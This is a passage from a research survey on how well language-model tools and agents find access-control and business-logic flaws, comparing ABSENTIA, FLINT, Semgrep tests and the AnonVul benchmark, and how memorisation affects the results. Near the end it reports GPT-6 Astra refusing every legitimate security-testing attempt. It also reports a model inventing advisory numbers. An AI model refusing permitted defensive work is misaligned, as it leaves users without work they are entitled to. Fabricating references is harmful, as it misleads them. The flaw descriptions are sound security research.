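A tool got credit only if it described the known flaw, as judged by another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. One of the researchers repeated 85 of these judgements without seeing the model's answers and agreed with the model on 81. Semgrep scored zero despite making 6,398 reports on the 30 vulnerable versions.

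The agent that explored freely could take up to 200 steps but used only 59 on average. In 24 of the 30 runs it treated the audit as finished and stopped, and in the other six it stopped because it had filled its context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. Even 200 steps would have been too few to open every route of the median application one by one.

ABSENTIA missed 11 flaws. In three cases, its list of routes omitted the vulnerable one. In the other eight, an agent read the vulnerable route but did not report the flaw.

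Repeated runs gave fairly steady results. Duarte and colleagues ran ABSENTIA five times on each of the eight smallest applications, and on six of them it found the flaw every time or missed it every time. On average, a single run found 68% of the eight flaws. The larger applications had one run each, so a difference of one or two flaws between two setups means little.

### What the list of routes contributes

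Duarte and colleagues also tried a version that gave each route its own agent but asked the agent only for the type of weakness and a reason, without requiring it to state a guarantee or give a request that would break it. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, then checked a sample of each setup's reports against the code.

| Setup | Flaws found (of 30) | Reports per application | Reports that Opus 4.8 confirmed |
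|---|---|---|---|
| Free exploration | 3 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One agent per route | 18 | 119 | 40.5% |
| One agent per route, with stated guarantees | 19 | 77 | 50.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from making the model read every route. Asking it to write down the intended rule helped it find only one more flaw, which could easily be due to chance. This is a little surprising, because a missing check is a flaw only relative to some rule. The agents that did not write the rule down presumably inferred it anyway, or relied on a general expectation that such pages should have a check. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

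Stating the guarantee reduced the number of reports by a third without losing known flaws, but it is less clear that the remaining reports were more accurate. One of the researchers judged 100 reports that Opus had also judged, without seeing Opus's decisions. The researcher and Opus both treated 73 of them as claims about authorization. Of these, Opus confirmed 50% of ABSENTIA's reports and 43% of the simpler version's, while the researcher confirmed 42% and 43%. Duarte and colleagues therefore say that the human review did not reproduce the gain in accuracy. The sample is small, but a security team considering ABSENTIA should probably expect more than half of its reports to be wrong.

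For 17 of the 19 flaws, ABSENTIA's report disappeared once the maintainers had fixed the code. This would seldom happen if the tool were flagging routes indiscriminately, so it probably doesn't find known flaws simply because it makes so many reports, roughly one for every four routes.

If 42% of the average application's 77 reports are right, it has about 32 confirmed reports, although the benchmark lists only one or a few flaws per application. These are not necessarily 32 unknown access-control flaws, because some reports concern other weaknesses and several may describe the same mistake. "Confirmed" also means only that a reader of the code agreed with the report, not that the maintainers did. Duarte and colleagues had not sent the maintainers these reports, because many unvetted reports would burden volunteers. ABSENTIA also gives most of the reports its highest confidence, so a reviewer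 would have to go through them in no particular order.

Using a stronger model to read the code helped less than providing the list of routes. Claude Sonnet 5 read the 27 vulnerable routes that ABSENTIA had located and reported the flaw in 22, compared with 19 for MiniMax-2.5, though it missed one flaw that MiniMax-2.5 had found. When Sonnet 5 repeated the listing step for the other three applications, it also failed to find the vulnerable routes.

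At MiniMax-2.5 prices, an audit cost about 20 cents per route, with a median total of $44 and a range of $2 to $316. Later audits can cost less because ABSENTIA reuses its verdict on any route whose files have not changed. In the median case, it could reuse 37% of its verdicts.

### How a check on the wrong record can look correct

Agents sometimes read code that contains a permission check and miss that the check is inadequate. Suppose that each customer of the billing application belongs to an organization, and that a request for an invoice includes both the organization's number and the invoice's number. Semgrep gives an example in which the page refuses the request unless the invoice belongs to that organization. This check compares two numbers that the visitor supplied but doesn't establish whether the visitor belongs to the organization, so a hurried reviewer could mistake it for authorization.

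In Semgrep's 2025 test, Claude Code found a real permission flaw, since published as CVE-2025-59034. A function that returned information about users stored the visitor's record in a variable called "user", then overwrote it with the record of the person whose information the visitor had requested. It then checked whether "user" had permission to modify "user". This check always passed because it compared the requested person with themselves. The whole flaw was within one function, which probably made it easier for the agent to notice.

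The mistake can be harder to see when a separate function decides permissions. The calling code often passes that function a short description of the record to be acted on. If a programmer fills in the description with the caller's own details instead of details read from the stored record, the function checks permission for an imaginary record that belongs to the caller. It approves the request, and the application then acts on whichever stored record the request named. The code can look correct because it calls the right function, specifies the right action and stops if permission is denied. Yang, Kang and colleagues showed code with this mistake to the model that FLINT uses. The model reported no authorization flaws when asked to find them, and it cited the useless check when asked whether anything restricted the action.

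In *Unsafe Code Detection Benchmark*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, Konstantinov and Iarlykanova call mistakes of this general sort "confusion vulnerabilities". Their collection has 33 Python examples. In some, the application checks permission for one object and acts on another. In others, it validates one item and processes many, or reads the same value from two parts of a request. The static analysers they tried detected none of the 33.

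Konstantinov and Iarlykanova trace many of these flaws to the good habits of separating validation from the code that carries out an action and moving common checks into shared functions. These habits make code tidier, but the program can end up checking one thing and using another. The speakers think language models can often follow such code across several files, but warn that the models' answers depend on the wording of the prompt and vary from run to run.

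### Letting a program decide whether a check works

FLINT is designed around the risk that a model will accept a check that only looks right. For each route, the model receives the request handler and the functions it calls. It lists the stored records the request selects, what the application does with each, and the lines that restrict who may do it. It must quote every line exactly. The model does not classify the route as vulnerable or safe.

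A conventional program then decides whether the quoted checks protect the records. It traces each value in a check back to its origin, which may be the logged-in caller, the request, a stored record or a constant. It accepts a check only if the check concerns both the caller and the record being accessed, stops the request on failure, and comes before the access on every path through the code. The permission must also be strong enough for the operation, so permission to read a record does not justify deleting it.

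By design, the program treats every record access the model lists as needing protection, but accepts the model's claim that a check protects the access only if there is proof. If the proof fails, the program reports why, and the model can point to another check, which has to pass the same tests. In the example with the imaginary record, the program rejects the check because none of the values in the description came from the stored record.

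Yang and colleagues also tried to defeat the program by instructing a model to get every disputed access accepted, using any real code that might pass for a restriction. In their first attempt, the program accepted three of the 34 known flaws the model attacked. They then added rules to close these holes, and the program accepted no access known to be unprotected in 34 such attempts. They expect that more attempts could find more holes.

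FLINT searched 57 popular open-source applications and found 112 flaws in 44 of them that had not been publicly reported before. Yang and colleagues reproduced each flaw on their own copy of the application, using two accounts with the lowest privileges the route allowed. In 41 cases the application checked the wrong object, in 40 it did not check access, and in another 12 it trusted an identity supplied in the request. Most of the flaws (82) let users read data without permission.

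The researchers reported all 112 flaws to the developers and name one vendor that has confirmed a report. They examined the applications in October and November 2026, so the other developers had little time to reply. Until they do, the reproductions show only that the implemented policy allows these requests, not that the intended policy denies them. Few developers would defend a page that lets one ordinary user delete another's data, but 82 of the flaws only expose data, and some developers may well reply that they meant it to be visible.

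### How general coding agents compare

Yang and colleagues tested FLINT on flaws that developers had acknowledged. They collected 69 pairs of code versions from 35 repositories, each pair showing a route before and after a published fix. They compared FLINT with Claude Code and with Codex CLI, a similar coding agent from OpenAI. Both agents ran on the same model as FLINT, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers told the agents which route to examine and let them read the whole repository. They also gave the model, without tools, the same code that FLINT gives it and asked it to find flaws. The percentages are averages over repositories, because one repository supplied 15 of the 69 pairs.

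| Setup | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, without tools | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |
| Codex CLI | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |

The general agents did better than the specialized tool, FLINT. Most of the gap came from repaired code, where FLINT's program could not verify a new check that an agent correctly accepted. Yang and colleagues developed FLINT while running it on these same pairs, which should have given it an advantage and makes the agents' lead more convincing. FLINT costs about a fifth to a quarter as much per route as Claude Code.

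FLINT's results also depend heavily on the model. With the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it separated only 29.6% of the pairs, partly because that model more often failed to list any access to a record. The researchers had written their prompts using the smaller, original model. A repeat run with the original model gave similar results on vulnerable code but flagged 34 fixed versions, up from 21.

FLINT identified the actual flaw more often than Claude Code or Codex CLI when Yang and colleagues tested them on 41 vulnerable routes from their own search for unknown flaws. FLINT flagged 33 routes and identified the flaw in 28. Claude Code flagged 34 but identified the flaw in only 21, and Codex CLI flagged 40 but identified it in 23. An agent that flags a route for the wrong reason could lead a developer to repair something harmless and leave the flaw in place.

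The comparison probably underrates the agents a little. An agent's report counted as correct only if it pointed within five lines of the vulnerable access, but a correct explanation may point elsewhere, such as to where a check should go. The flaws also came from the researchers' search with FLINT, so the set may lean towards flaws that FLINT is good at finding.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether a misleading check deceives the agents. They took repaired routes and subtly spoiled the repair, for example by requiring a weaker permission, checking the wrong user or ignoring a failed check. Of 31 such routes, Claude Code flagged 27, Codex CLI 30 and FLINT 24, while the model without tools flagged only 14. So agents that can look up what a check does usually catch a faulty one, at least when the researchers have pointed them to the route. Claude Code also accepted most of the genuine repairs.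 It told the genuine repair from the spoiled one 24 times, compared with 18 for FLINT.

Real misleading checks were harder. Of 32 confirmed flaws where an existing check failed to protect the record, Claude Code located the vulnerable access in 12, Codex CLI in 15 and FLINT in 18. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. All three did slightly better on flaws with no check beyond the login.

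### Is the hard part finding the route or judging it?

An agent that searched whole applications found three of 30 flaws, while agents directed to a route flagged more than 90% of the vulnerable routes. This contrast exaggerates the effect of search because the experiments used different models, flaws and scoring rules. Duarte and colleagues required a report to describe the known flaw, whereas Yang and colleagues accepted any report inside the right route. A fairer comparison is the share of separated pairs, which was 10% for the agent that had to search and between 74% and 80% for the agents that did not.

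ABSENTIA provides cleaner evidence, because the model and the applications stayed the same while the number of flaws found rose from three to 18. Reading every route took far more computation than the free agent used, so the gain came partly from extra effort. But the free agent stopped on its own with most of its steps unused, and Opus 4.8 judged 74% of its few reports correct. This suggests that the model can recognize these flaws but doesn't look at enough code.

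Semgrep's later tests show a similar pattern, although the company sells a product that performs the search step and has an interest in the result. Its *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) scores models by F1, an average that is high only if a tool finds most of the real flaws and most of its reports are correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 20% with a prompt alone and 61% when Semgrep's product listed the routes and directed the model to them. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 28% to 53%. These figures come from one run on one set of IDORs.

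Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) tested five models on a single difficult application with 27 known IDORs. When Semgrep patched a flaw that a model had reported and rescanned the code, the report always disappeared. The models almost never flagged safe code that resembled a flaw. Yet each scan found only about 15% of the flaws, and all five models missed the same 19.

About half of those 19 had authorization logic spread over several parts of the application, and the others were simple. The models found the missing ownership check in the code for downloading files but overlooked the same mistake in the code for documents, prompts and tools. Semgrep thinks this is because insecure file downloads appear in every tutorial. The models may never have opened the other code, or they may have read it and seen nothing wrong. We can't tell which from Semgrep's figures, and the explanation could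 differ from one flaw to the next.

More capable models may need less help with the search. In Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026), Claude Opus 5 found 58.8% of the IDORs in the company's usual test with only a prompt, while Opus 4.8 had found 14.3%. Most of the improvement came from finding more flaws, since the share of reports that were correct rose only from 68.0% to 74.1%. As of August 2026, the next best model found 34.5%. However, a more capable model doesn't always find more flaws. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked Claude Mythos in the upper half of 17 setups for the accuracy of its reports but 15th for the share of IDORs it found, though Mythos ran in a different scaffold from the others.

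Judgement matters more once a tool has solved most of the search. Of ABSENTIA's 11 misses, eight happened after an agent had read the vulnerable route. The line between the two abilities is also less clear than this count suggests. Without tools, DeepSeek's model flagged fewer than half of the vulnerable routes, even though it had the code for the route and the functions it called. The same model flagged over 90% when an agent program let it consult the rest of the repository. To judge a route well, a model may have to find out what a permission function does or which checks the framework runs automatically, and that is a search too. (The agents also spent longer on each route, which may account for some of the difference.)

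On this evidence, when undirected agents miss a flaw, it is usually because they read too little of the code. That does not explain why so many of the reports are wrong.

### False reports of intended behaviour

Yang and colleagues ran FLINT on five whole applications with 786 routes in total. It reported a definite problem in 385 routes, almost half, so a reviewer would have to rely on its ranking. The researchers read the 24 reports in the highest rank, which contains those where the model's output also acknowledged an attack. They judged eight to be real or plausible flaws, two of them already known. Seven more had little impact, and nine were not flaws.

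Five of those nine described intended behaviour. Another concerned a page that the documentation described as public, and in two more the model had specified a stricter permission than the application required. So in eight of the nine, FLINT got the intended policy wrong. Tracing the code correctly could not prevent these errors, because FLINT's program was verifying the absence of checks that the application was not meant to have.

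FLINT has this weakness because it doesn't accept the model's answers without verifying them. One of the five applications had many pages that anyone may read, and the model often answered, apparently correctly, that these needed no restriction. FLINT still kept the reports, but in a low rank where this application accounted for 111 of 156 entries. A program can verify that a check exists, but not that a page needs none, because that depends on what the developer wanted.

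Believing the model would also mean missing some real flaws. In one shop application, a page for editing customers' details checked that the staff member had permission to manage customers, but it looked up the person to edit among all users, including administrators. The model decided that no further check was needed. FLINT kept the report because the existing check concerned the staff member's job and not the record being edited, and the flaw turned out to be serious.

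The agents in Semgrep's 2025 test made the same sort of false report, frequently flagging pages, such as public profiles, that the developers had meant everyone to see. Semgrep illustrates the problem with two nearly identical functions that look up a user by number. One returns the user's address and passport number, while the other returns only a user name and e-mail address, which Semgrep assumes the developers meant to be public. Little in the code besides the field names distinguishes the two functions, and the developers of another application might well want e-mail addresses kept private.

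A better model may make fewer errors from misreading code. Duarte and colleagues also ran ABSENTIA on artificial Python programs with injection flaws, where they knew which cases were safe. Replacing MiniMax-2.5 with Claude Sonnet 5 cut the share of safe cases flagged from 42% to 14%, at about six times the price. But the rule against injection is the same in every program, so the model did not have to work out what the developer intended. The improvement may not carry over to permission checks, because whether a page should be public depends on that intent.

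Tests built from published fixes, such as the 69 pairs and BAC-BENCH (detection), cannot measure how often models make this mistake, because they leave out behaviour that the maintainers chose to keep. A model can classify the fixed version as safe by recognizing a working check, so it never has to identify a page that is fine without one. The safe code in Semgrep's test of five models may have the same limitation, since the company's one example is safe because only administrators can use it. The 24 reports that Yang and colleagues read by hand are a small sample from five applications, but they come closer than any of these benchmarks to measuring whether a model can identify when a developer wanted no check.

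## Do models discover business-logic flaws, or remember them?

Another weakness of tests built from published fixes is that the model's training data may describe the flaws. Suppose the billing application is open source, and its maintainers once published an advisory saying that any customer could open another customer's invoice. A model that has memorized the advisory can look at the old code and correctly report that only an invoice's owner should be able to read it. The report would look the same if the model had worked out the rule from the code. But a model that depends on memorization would be little help with a private application that nobody has written about.

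Memorization is a particular problem for flaws that depend on intent, because the security advisory states the rule that the code leaves out. A model that recalls the advisory can skip inferring that rule, which is the step researchers want to measure.

Duarte and colleagues dealt with this by choosing flaws published after the model's training data ended. AnonVul, the benchmark by Yang, Xu and colleagues, instead hides which product the model is testing.

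### How AnonVul hides a product

Yang and colleagues found 154 suitable flaws in advisories published between January 2025 and 1 March 2026, and rebuilt 132 of them as running applications in nine programming languages. The other 22 needed software the researchers couldn't obtain or had too little public documentation. For each flaw, they recorded who the attacker is, which object needs protection, what effect the application should prevent and how the fixed version behaves.

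They then removed anything that could identify the product, such as its name, version and advisory numbers. They also changed page addresses and technical settings, which can identify a product in combination. They kept the roles, permissions, workflows and relationships between objects, because an agent needs these to work out what the application should forbid. Finally, they confirmed that the altered application still had the flaw and that its fixed version did not.

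The Graylog flaw is an example of what this process preserves. It let an ordinary user create an access token for an administrator's account, because the code checked whether the user had general permission to create tokens when it should have checked whether the user had authority over that account. NVD's *CVE-2025-53106 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, dates from July 2025 and lists version 6.2.4 as fixed.

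In AnonVul, Graylog is called "operations-console", and the researchers disguised 14 other details. They kept the two kinds of user, the tokens and the rule about whose tokens each kind may create. The hidden monitor fires only if a caller without permission obtains a real token for somebody else. Yang and colleagues reviewed each flaw's test runs and found no case where a monitor was wrong.

The researchers use Graylog as an example of models relying on memory, but the example is ambiguous. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded after noting that Graylog's known vulnerabilities might include authorization bypasses. But it wrote only a placeholder for the advisory number, with the wrong year, so it may have had a hunch about the product without remembering this flaw. Three other models also tried to recall known flaws and failed. When the researchers disguised the product, the success rate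 on this flaw fell by 40%.

### Results with and without source code

Yang and colleagues tested six models, each running as an agent. In black-box tests, the agent could only use the running application. In grey-box tests, it could also read the source code. Each agent had one attempt per flaw in each setting, with limits of 20 minutes and $5. An attempt succeeded only if the agent made the forbidden effect happen.

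| Model | Black-box | Grey-box | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.70% | 26.52% | 23.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.91% | 21.21% | 18.56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.36% | 25.00% | 18.18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.64% | 21.21% | 17.42% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.55% | 6.82% | 5.68% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.52% | 7.58% | 4.55% |
| All six | 11.11% | 18.06% | 14.58% |

Access to source code helped every model and more than doubled GPT-5.4's success rate. Even so, 82% of the grey-box attempts failed.

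At least one model found 63 of the 132 flaws. Together, the models found 58 with source code and 41 without it. Two or more models found 43 of the 63, so their successes overlapped heavily.

MiniMax M2.5 did far worse in AnonVul than in ABSENTIA, where it found 19 of 30 flaws after the scaffold made it read every route. We can't tell how much of the gap the disguise caused, because AnonVul is also harder in other ways. The agent has to decide where to look and must carry out the violation as well as describe it, and its $5 limit is about a ninth of ABSENTIA's median cost.

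Models succeeded on authorization flaws 9 percentage points more often than on the other flaws, and on workflow flaws about 12 points less often than on the rest. No model succeeded on any flaw in the "semantic context" category, which seems to test inferring intent most directly because it requires an agent to interpret what something means within the application. However, the reported success rates imply that this category has only about six flaws. Six flaws drawn at random from the benchmark would all be unsolved about 2% of the time, and since the researchers compared many categories, one could plausibly have scored zero by chance.

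### Why the agents failed

Yang and colleagues read the records of all 1,353 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause.

| Main cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Did not work out the rule | 34.6% | Never realized that a collaborator with read-only access should not see an unpublished release |
| Lost control of the test | 24.2% | Kept asking for made-up order numbers and never created an order to test with |
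| Pursued something else | 22.2% | Reported exposed installation files and never tested whether a coordinator could read another group's data |
| Misjudged the result | 14.4% | Took a page showing an "unauthorized" error as proof of access |
| Did not use the evidence | 4.5% | Noticed a missing ownership check in the source code but never tested it |

Not working out the rule caused 59% of Opus 4.8's failures and 49% of Sonnet 4.6's. Kimi K2.6, one of the weakest models, failed mostly because it lost control of its tests. The results for these three models suggest that inferring the rule becomes the main obstacle once an agent can handle the mechanics of testing, but GPT-5.4 is an exception because half of its failures came from pursuing something else.

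The categories also overlap. An agent may report exposed installation files because it doesn't know what this particular application should forbid and can only look for familiar problems. Not knowing the rule could therefore account for more than 35% of failures.

The unpublished release in the table belongs to Gitea, an application for sharing code. Opus 4.8 worked out, without source code, that read-only collaborators should not be able to get it. GPT-5.4, with the same access, reported four real defects in Gitea but missed this one, so the attempt counts as a failure on AnonVul. The best score of 23% is therefore how often Opus 4.8 found one chosen flaw, and it probably found something worth fixing more often than that.

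### What a product's name gives away

To measure the effect of the disguise, Yang and colleagues restored the product names and versions for 20 flaws and ran all six models again in both settings. The success rate rose from 21.25% (51 of 240 attempts) to 40.83% (98 of 240), although the agents received no information about the flaw itself. The researchers had chosen the 20 flaws for a balanced mix of earlier successes and failures. Because the starting rate was above the benchmark's average, luck in the original runs would tend to lower the rate on a repeat, which makes the increase more convincing.

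With the name, 64 attempts changed from failure to success, but 17 changed from success to failure. On Gitea, Kimi K2.6 recalled several old vulnerabilities, spent its attempt on them, and missed the flaw it was supposed to find. Some of the 17 reversals are probably due to chance, since each result comes from a single attempt.

Some of the increase may come from knowing the product rather than remembering an advisory about the flaw. With Copyparty, a program for sharing files, agents succeeded in two of 12 attempts when the name was hidden and in all 12 when it was visible. In the run that Yang and colleagues describe, Sonnet 4.6 recalled how Copyparty's search feature works, which anyone could learn from the manual. Across all attempts with visible names, agents explicitly drew on some prior knowledge in 31% and on knowledge of vulnerabilities in 24%. The true shares may be higher, because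 a model can use what it knows without writing it down.

Knowing the product also seems to have helped agents work out the rules. With names visible, 4.9% of failures came from not working out the rule, compared with 34.6% in the main test. The drop is large, but the comparison is rough because the main test covered all 132 flaws. Some of the later records were also incomplete, and the researchers assigned many of those failures to lost control by default. An agent that recognizes Gitea may know from the documentation what a read-only collaborator is for, or it may remember the advisory. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

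### Does the disguise remove fair evidence?

Names are often the best evidence of what code is for. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) had models summarize code before and after replacing its names with meaningless or misleading ones. GPT-4o recognized a Minesweeper game from the original code but could only describe the altered version line by line. On code like this, removing names cut the models' scores for summarizing whole classes (groups of related functions and data) by 11 to 29 points. The effect was much smaller on solutions to programming puzzles, where variables mostly have names like "a" and "n".

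The same study gives a reason to distrust names. Renaming also made models worse at predicting a program's output, even though it doesn't change the output. On the programming puzzles, the share of correct first answers fell from 85% to 71%. Le and colleagues think names prompt models to retrieve memorized patterns. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may depend less on names.

AnonVul's disguise is much milder than this, because it keeps the words for roles, permissions and objects. An agent that sees "administrator" and "access token" can still reason about who should create tokens for whom. But the agent can't use the product's reputation or the public documentation that an ordinary tester would consult. The disguise may also waste an agent's time. In one run, Kimi K2.6 kept guessing at historical vulnerabilities, even making up advisory numbers, and never settled on a rule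 to test.

For a company's private billing application, the 21% figure from the disguised test is probably the better guide, since no model has read about that application. For a popular open-source product, hiding the name makes the task artificially hard, so the 41% figure is closer to what a tester would experience. But that figure is partly due to models remembering known flaws, which wouldn't help a tester looking for new ones.

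### More time and stronger models

The limits of 20 minutes and $5 are tight for work that can take a person days. Yang and colleagues therefore chose ten flaws that all six models had missed and allowed 60 minutes and $50 per attempt. They also added two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Eight of the 160 planned attempts succeeded, and those eight covered three of the ten flaws. Five of the eight finished within the original limits, so the higher limits can account for at most three of the successes.

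GPT-5.6 Sol had four of the eight successes, so at least one of the quick successes must have come from an older model that had missed the same flaw before. Luck evidently matters, and an agent with several tries at each flaw would presumably find more. More money didn't help an agent testing the wrong idea. On one flaw, GPT-5.6 Sol spent the full hour and $27.62 testing features such as password resets and never found the problem.

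GPT-6 Astra's ability remains unmeasured because all 20 of its attempts ended in a refusal, and Yang and colleagues rightly left it unranked. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warned before the release that the model's safeguards could block legitimate work, including defensive security, and it at first limited the model's advanced abilities to a small group of testers. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the released version reviews and patches code but declines to create working demonstrations of an attack. AnonVul requires an agent to cause the forbidden effect, which probably explains the refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the model can refuse more broadly for users flagged as high risk, so a team with different access might have obtained a result.

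OpenAI's own tests don't show whether models discover business-logic flaws or remember them. The company worried that Astra had seen an existing set of browser flaws, so it built a new set from 20 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on the new set than GPT-5.6 Sol, but exploiting known flaws in a browser engine is a different task from working out who should be allowed to read an invoice.

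The six models in the main test are also behind the current frontier. In Semgrep's test on source code, Claude Opus 5 found about four times as many IDORs as Opus 4.8, which had the best score on AnonVul. AnonVul's figures measure what models could do with little time in mid-2026, and newer models may well score much higher.

### Other ways to rule out memory

Several other 2026 studies use dates to control for memory. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) compared Linux kernel flaws from before 2025 with flaws from 2025 and found that prior exposure gave models no measurable advantage. But the best model in the study was right only 52.1% of the time on a task where guessing gives 50%, and models that do so badly on both sets can't show much benefit from memory. The result is therefore only weak evidence against AnonVul. The 2025 set also contains no access-control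 flaws.

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) tested five stronger models and likewise found no significant difference in how often they reasoned wrongly between flaws published before and after their training. The flaws it tested involve memory and similar resources, so the models did not have to infer a rule specific to one application. Remembering an advisory may be less useful when the code already shows what is wrong.

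Testing an agent on a recent flaw doesn't ensure that it discovers the flaw itself if it can look it up. *SIExBench* (2026), which tests repairs to code that exposes sensitive information, blocked network access but found that one model's provider was still running web searches on its own servers. The system fixed 64 defects with search on and 58 with it off. AnonVul's disguise also offers some protection against lookup, because an agent that doesn't know the product's name has little to search for.

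*PatchBench* (2026) moves old flaws into newer versions of the same programs and alters the code around them, so that a memorized patch no longer fits. This suits the memory errors it covers, but it would work less well for the invoice page, because changing the code doesn't change the rule, which a model could have memorized from the advisory.

Models score much higher when they are given the files that contain the flaws and the product's name is visible. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten small, cheap models the files containing 95 known flaws, 37 of which concerned authorization or authentication. The best model correctly described 65 of the 95 in at least one of four tries. Among the 37 authorization and authentication flaws, those in JavaScript applications were the easiest, and on average eight of the ten models found each one. Simecek and colleagues, whose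 company sells a tool for finding flaws, acknowledge that the models may have seen the published advisories. The results are impressive for such cheap models, but they can't settle whether the models inferred the rules or remembered the flaws.

The surest way to rule out that a model is remembering an advisory is to have it look for flaws that nobody has published. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made this argument in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, which appeared when Anthropic announced the model. They report that Mythos Preview found many unknown logic flaws and can "reliably distinguish" what code is meant to do from what it does. As an example, they say the model understands that a login function should admit only authorized users. Nearly every login function has that rule, so the example is weak evidence that the model can work out rules that differ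 between applications. Carlini and colleagues give no success rate for logic flaws, and they note that such findings are harder to verify than memory errors. They withheld the details because the flaws had no fixes yet.

The 112 previously unreported flaws that Yang, Kang and colleagues found with FLINT are better evidence, because they all concern access control and the researchers reproduced each one. Liu and colleagues found similar evidence in repair, where one model's patch also fixed a flaw that nobody had yet disclosed. No model could have recalled an advisory in either case. But FLINT searched popular applications, and its model may have learned from their documentation who was supposed to see what, so its success rate could be lower on an unfamiliar private application.

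## How well do models infer rules from documentation, names and other programs?

A model can fairly learn who is supposed to see what by reading a product's manual, but not by recalling a security advisory. It may also find signs of the developer's intent in the code's names and comments, or compare the program with others that do the same job. Any of these can mislead it, because manuals go out of date, programmers choose names badly, and a developer may have good reasons to do something differently from everyone else.

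### Testing what the documentation promises

If a function splits a list into chunks, joining the chunks should give back the original list. Property-based testing checks a general rule like this on many automatically generated inputs, whereas an ordinary test checks a few examples the developer thought of. The hard part is coming up with rules worth testing. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 come up with them.

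The agent reads a Python module's documentation and source code, along with other code that uses the module, and then proposes properties the module should have. Its instructions allow only properties with explicit support in the documentation, the comments or the way other code relies on the module. The agent turns each property into a test and runs it. If the test fails, the agent decides whether the code or the test is at fault. It corrects a bad test and tries again. If it concludes that the code is wrong, it writes a report with a short program that reproduces the problem. ABSENTIA's agents also state a guarantee and try to break it, but they only read the code. A failed test is firm evidence of how the code behaves, but it doesn't establish the intended behavior.

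Maaz and colleagues ran the agent on 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports, judged 28 (56%) to be valid bugs, and would have sent 16 of the 50 to the maintainers. The share of valid reports among all 984 is probably lower, because they drew the sample from the 80% that the model had scored highest. Under an improved scoring scheme, the model gave full marks to 21 reports, and 18 of those (86%) were valid.

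The two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the reports, with an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Anyone can rerun a failed test and see the same output, so they presumably disagreed about what the code was meant to do or how much a fault mattered.

The researchers sent five of the most interesting bugs to maintainers, who had merged fixes for three by the time of the paper. One was in NumPy, a numerical computing library, where a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, which that distribution never produces. Another bug was in a function that was supposed to split up a collection of data but kept returning the first chunk.

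The maintainers of the date library python-dateutil rejected one of the five. The agent had tested whether the library's Easter function always returns a Sunday, and found years in which it did not. The function can give the date according to the old Julian calendar, while Python calculates weekdays using the modern one. The maintainers said this was intended, although they agreed it was confusing.

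The agent made a similar mistake with LookupDict, a class in a popular library for fetching web pages. The name suggests a dictionary, and the class builds on Python's dictionary type, so the agent tested whether it behaved like one and found that it didn't. Someone had made the same complaint in 2022, and the maintainer had replied that LookupDict was never meant to behave like a dictionary.

A careful human tester could reasonably have made both guesses. Maaz and colleagues list as a limitation that the agent cannot tell a deliberate departure from a bug. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, they add that when code makes an implicit assumption, only the maintainers can decide the right property to test.

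### When the documentation is wrong

A tester who relies on documentation also assumes that it is accurate. *DocPrism* (2025), which describes a tool for finding conflicts between code and documentation, notes that developers have learned from long experience not to trust documentation. The tool tries to separate real conflicts from omissions in the documentation. More than 96% of the inconsistencies it reported were of a kind that implies an error in either the code or the documentation.

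Models are unreliable at comparing text with code just by reading them. *CASCADE* (2026) therefore has a model write tests from the documentation and runs them on the code. A failed test could mean that the code doesn't match the documentation or that the model misunderstood the documentation, so a second phase confirms that the test and the documentation agree.

Even a confirmed conflict between the documentation and the code doesn't show which is wrong. Suppose the billing application's manual says that customers can see only their own invoices, but the page shows them everyone's. If the manual is current, the page has a serious flaw. But perhaps the customers are the three partners, who decided last year to share their invoices, and nobody has updated the manual since. Developers often change code without updating the documentation, so a tool can't rely on the documentation to state the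 intended policy.

### Turning written policies into formal ones

Hospitals, universities and companies often have documents that set out who may do what. These are closer to the intended policy, P, than a description of how a function works, but someone has to turn them into formal rules before a computer can enforce them.

Two studies from November 2026 used language models to translate such documents into Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a format from the US standards institute NIST. An NGAC policy is a graph. Some links record membership, for instance that Ana is a customer. Others specify what a group may or may not do, or what the system must do when an event happens.

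*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) used models that run on a single local server to translate sentences into access control rules. Depending on the set-up, 30% to 64% of the translations exactly matched the rules that human annotators had written for the same sentences. Exact matching can miss correct translations, because there are often several correct ways to write a rule. The researchers also checked whether the translations were faithful to the sentences, and 95.7% of the 714 were.

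*Text2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has models clear up ambiguous wording before they extract rules, and passes doubtful sentences to several models at once. NIST's software loaded one of the resulting graphs and gave the expected answer for all 55 access decisions, but the researchers had derived those expected answers from the graph itself. The test therefore shows that the graph works, but not that it captures what the document's writers intended.

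These are good results for translation, and better than researchers could promise a year and a half earlier. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) gave models a specification of the requests to allow, and left the consistent generation of correct policies to future work.

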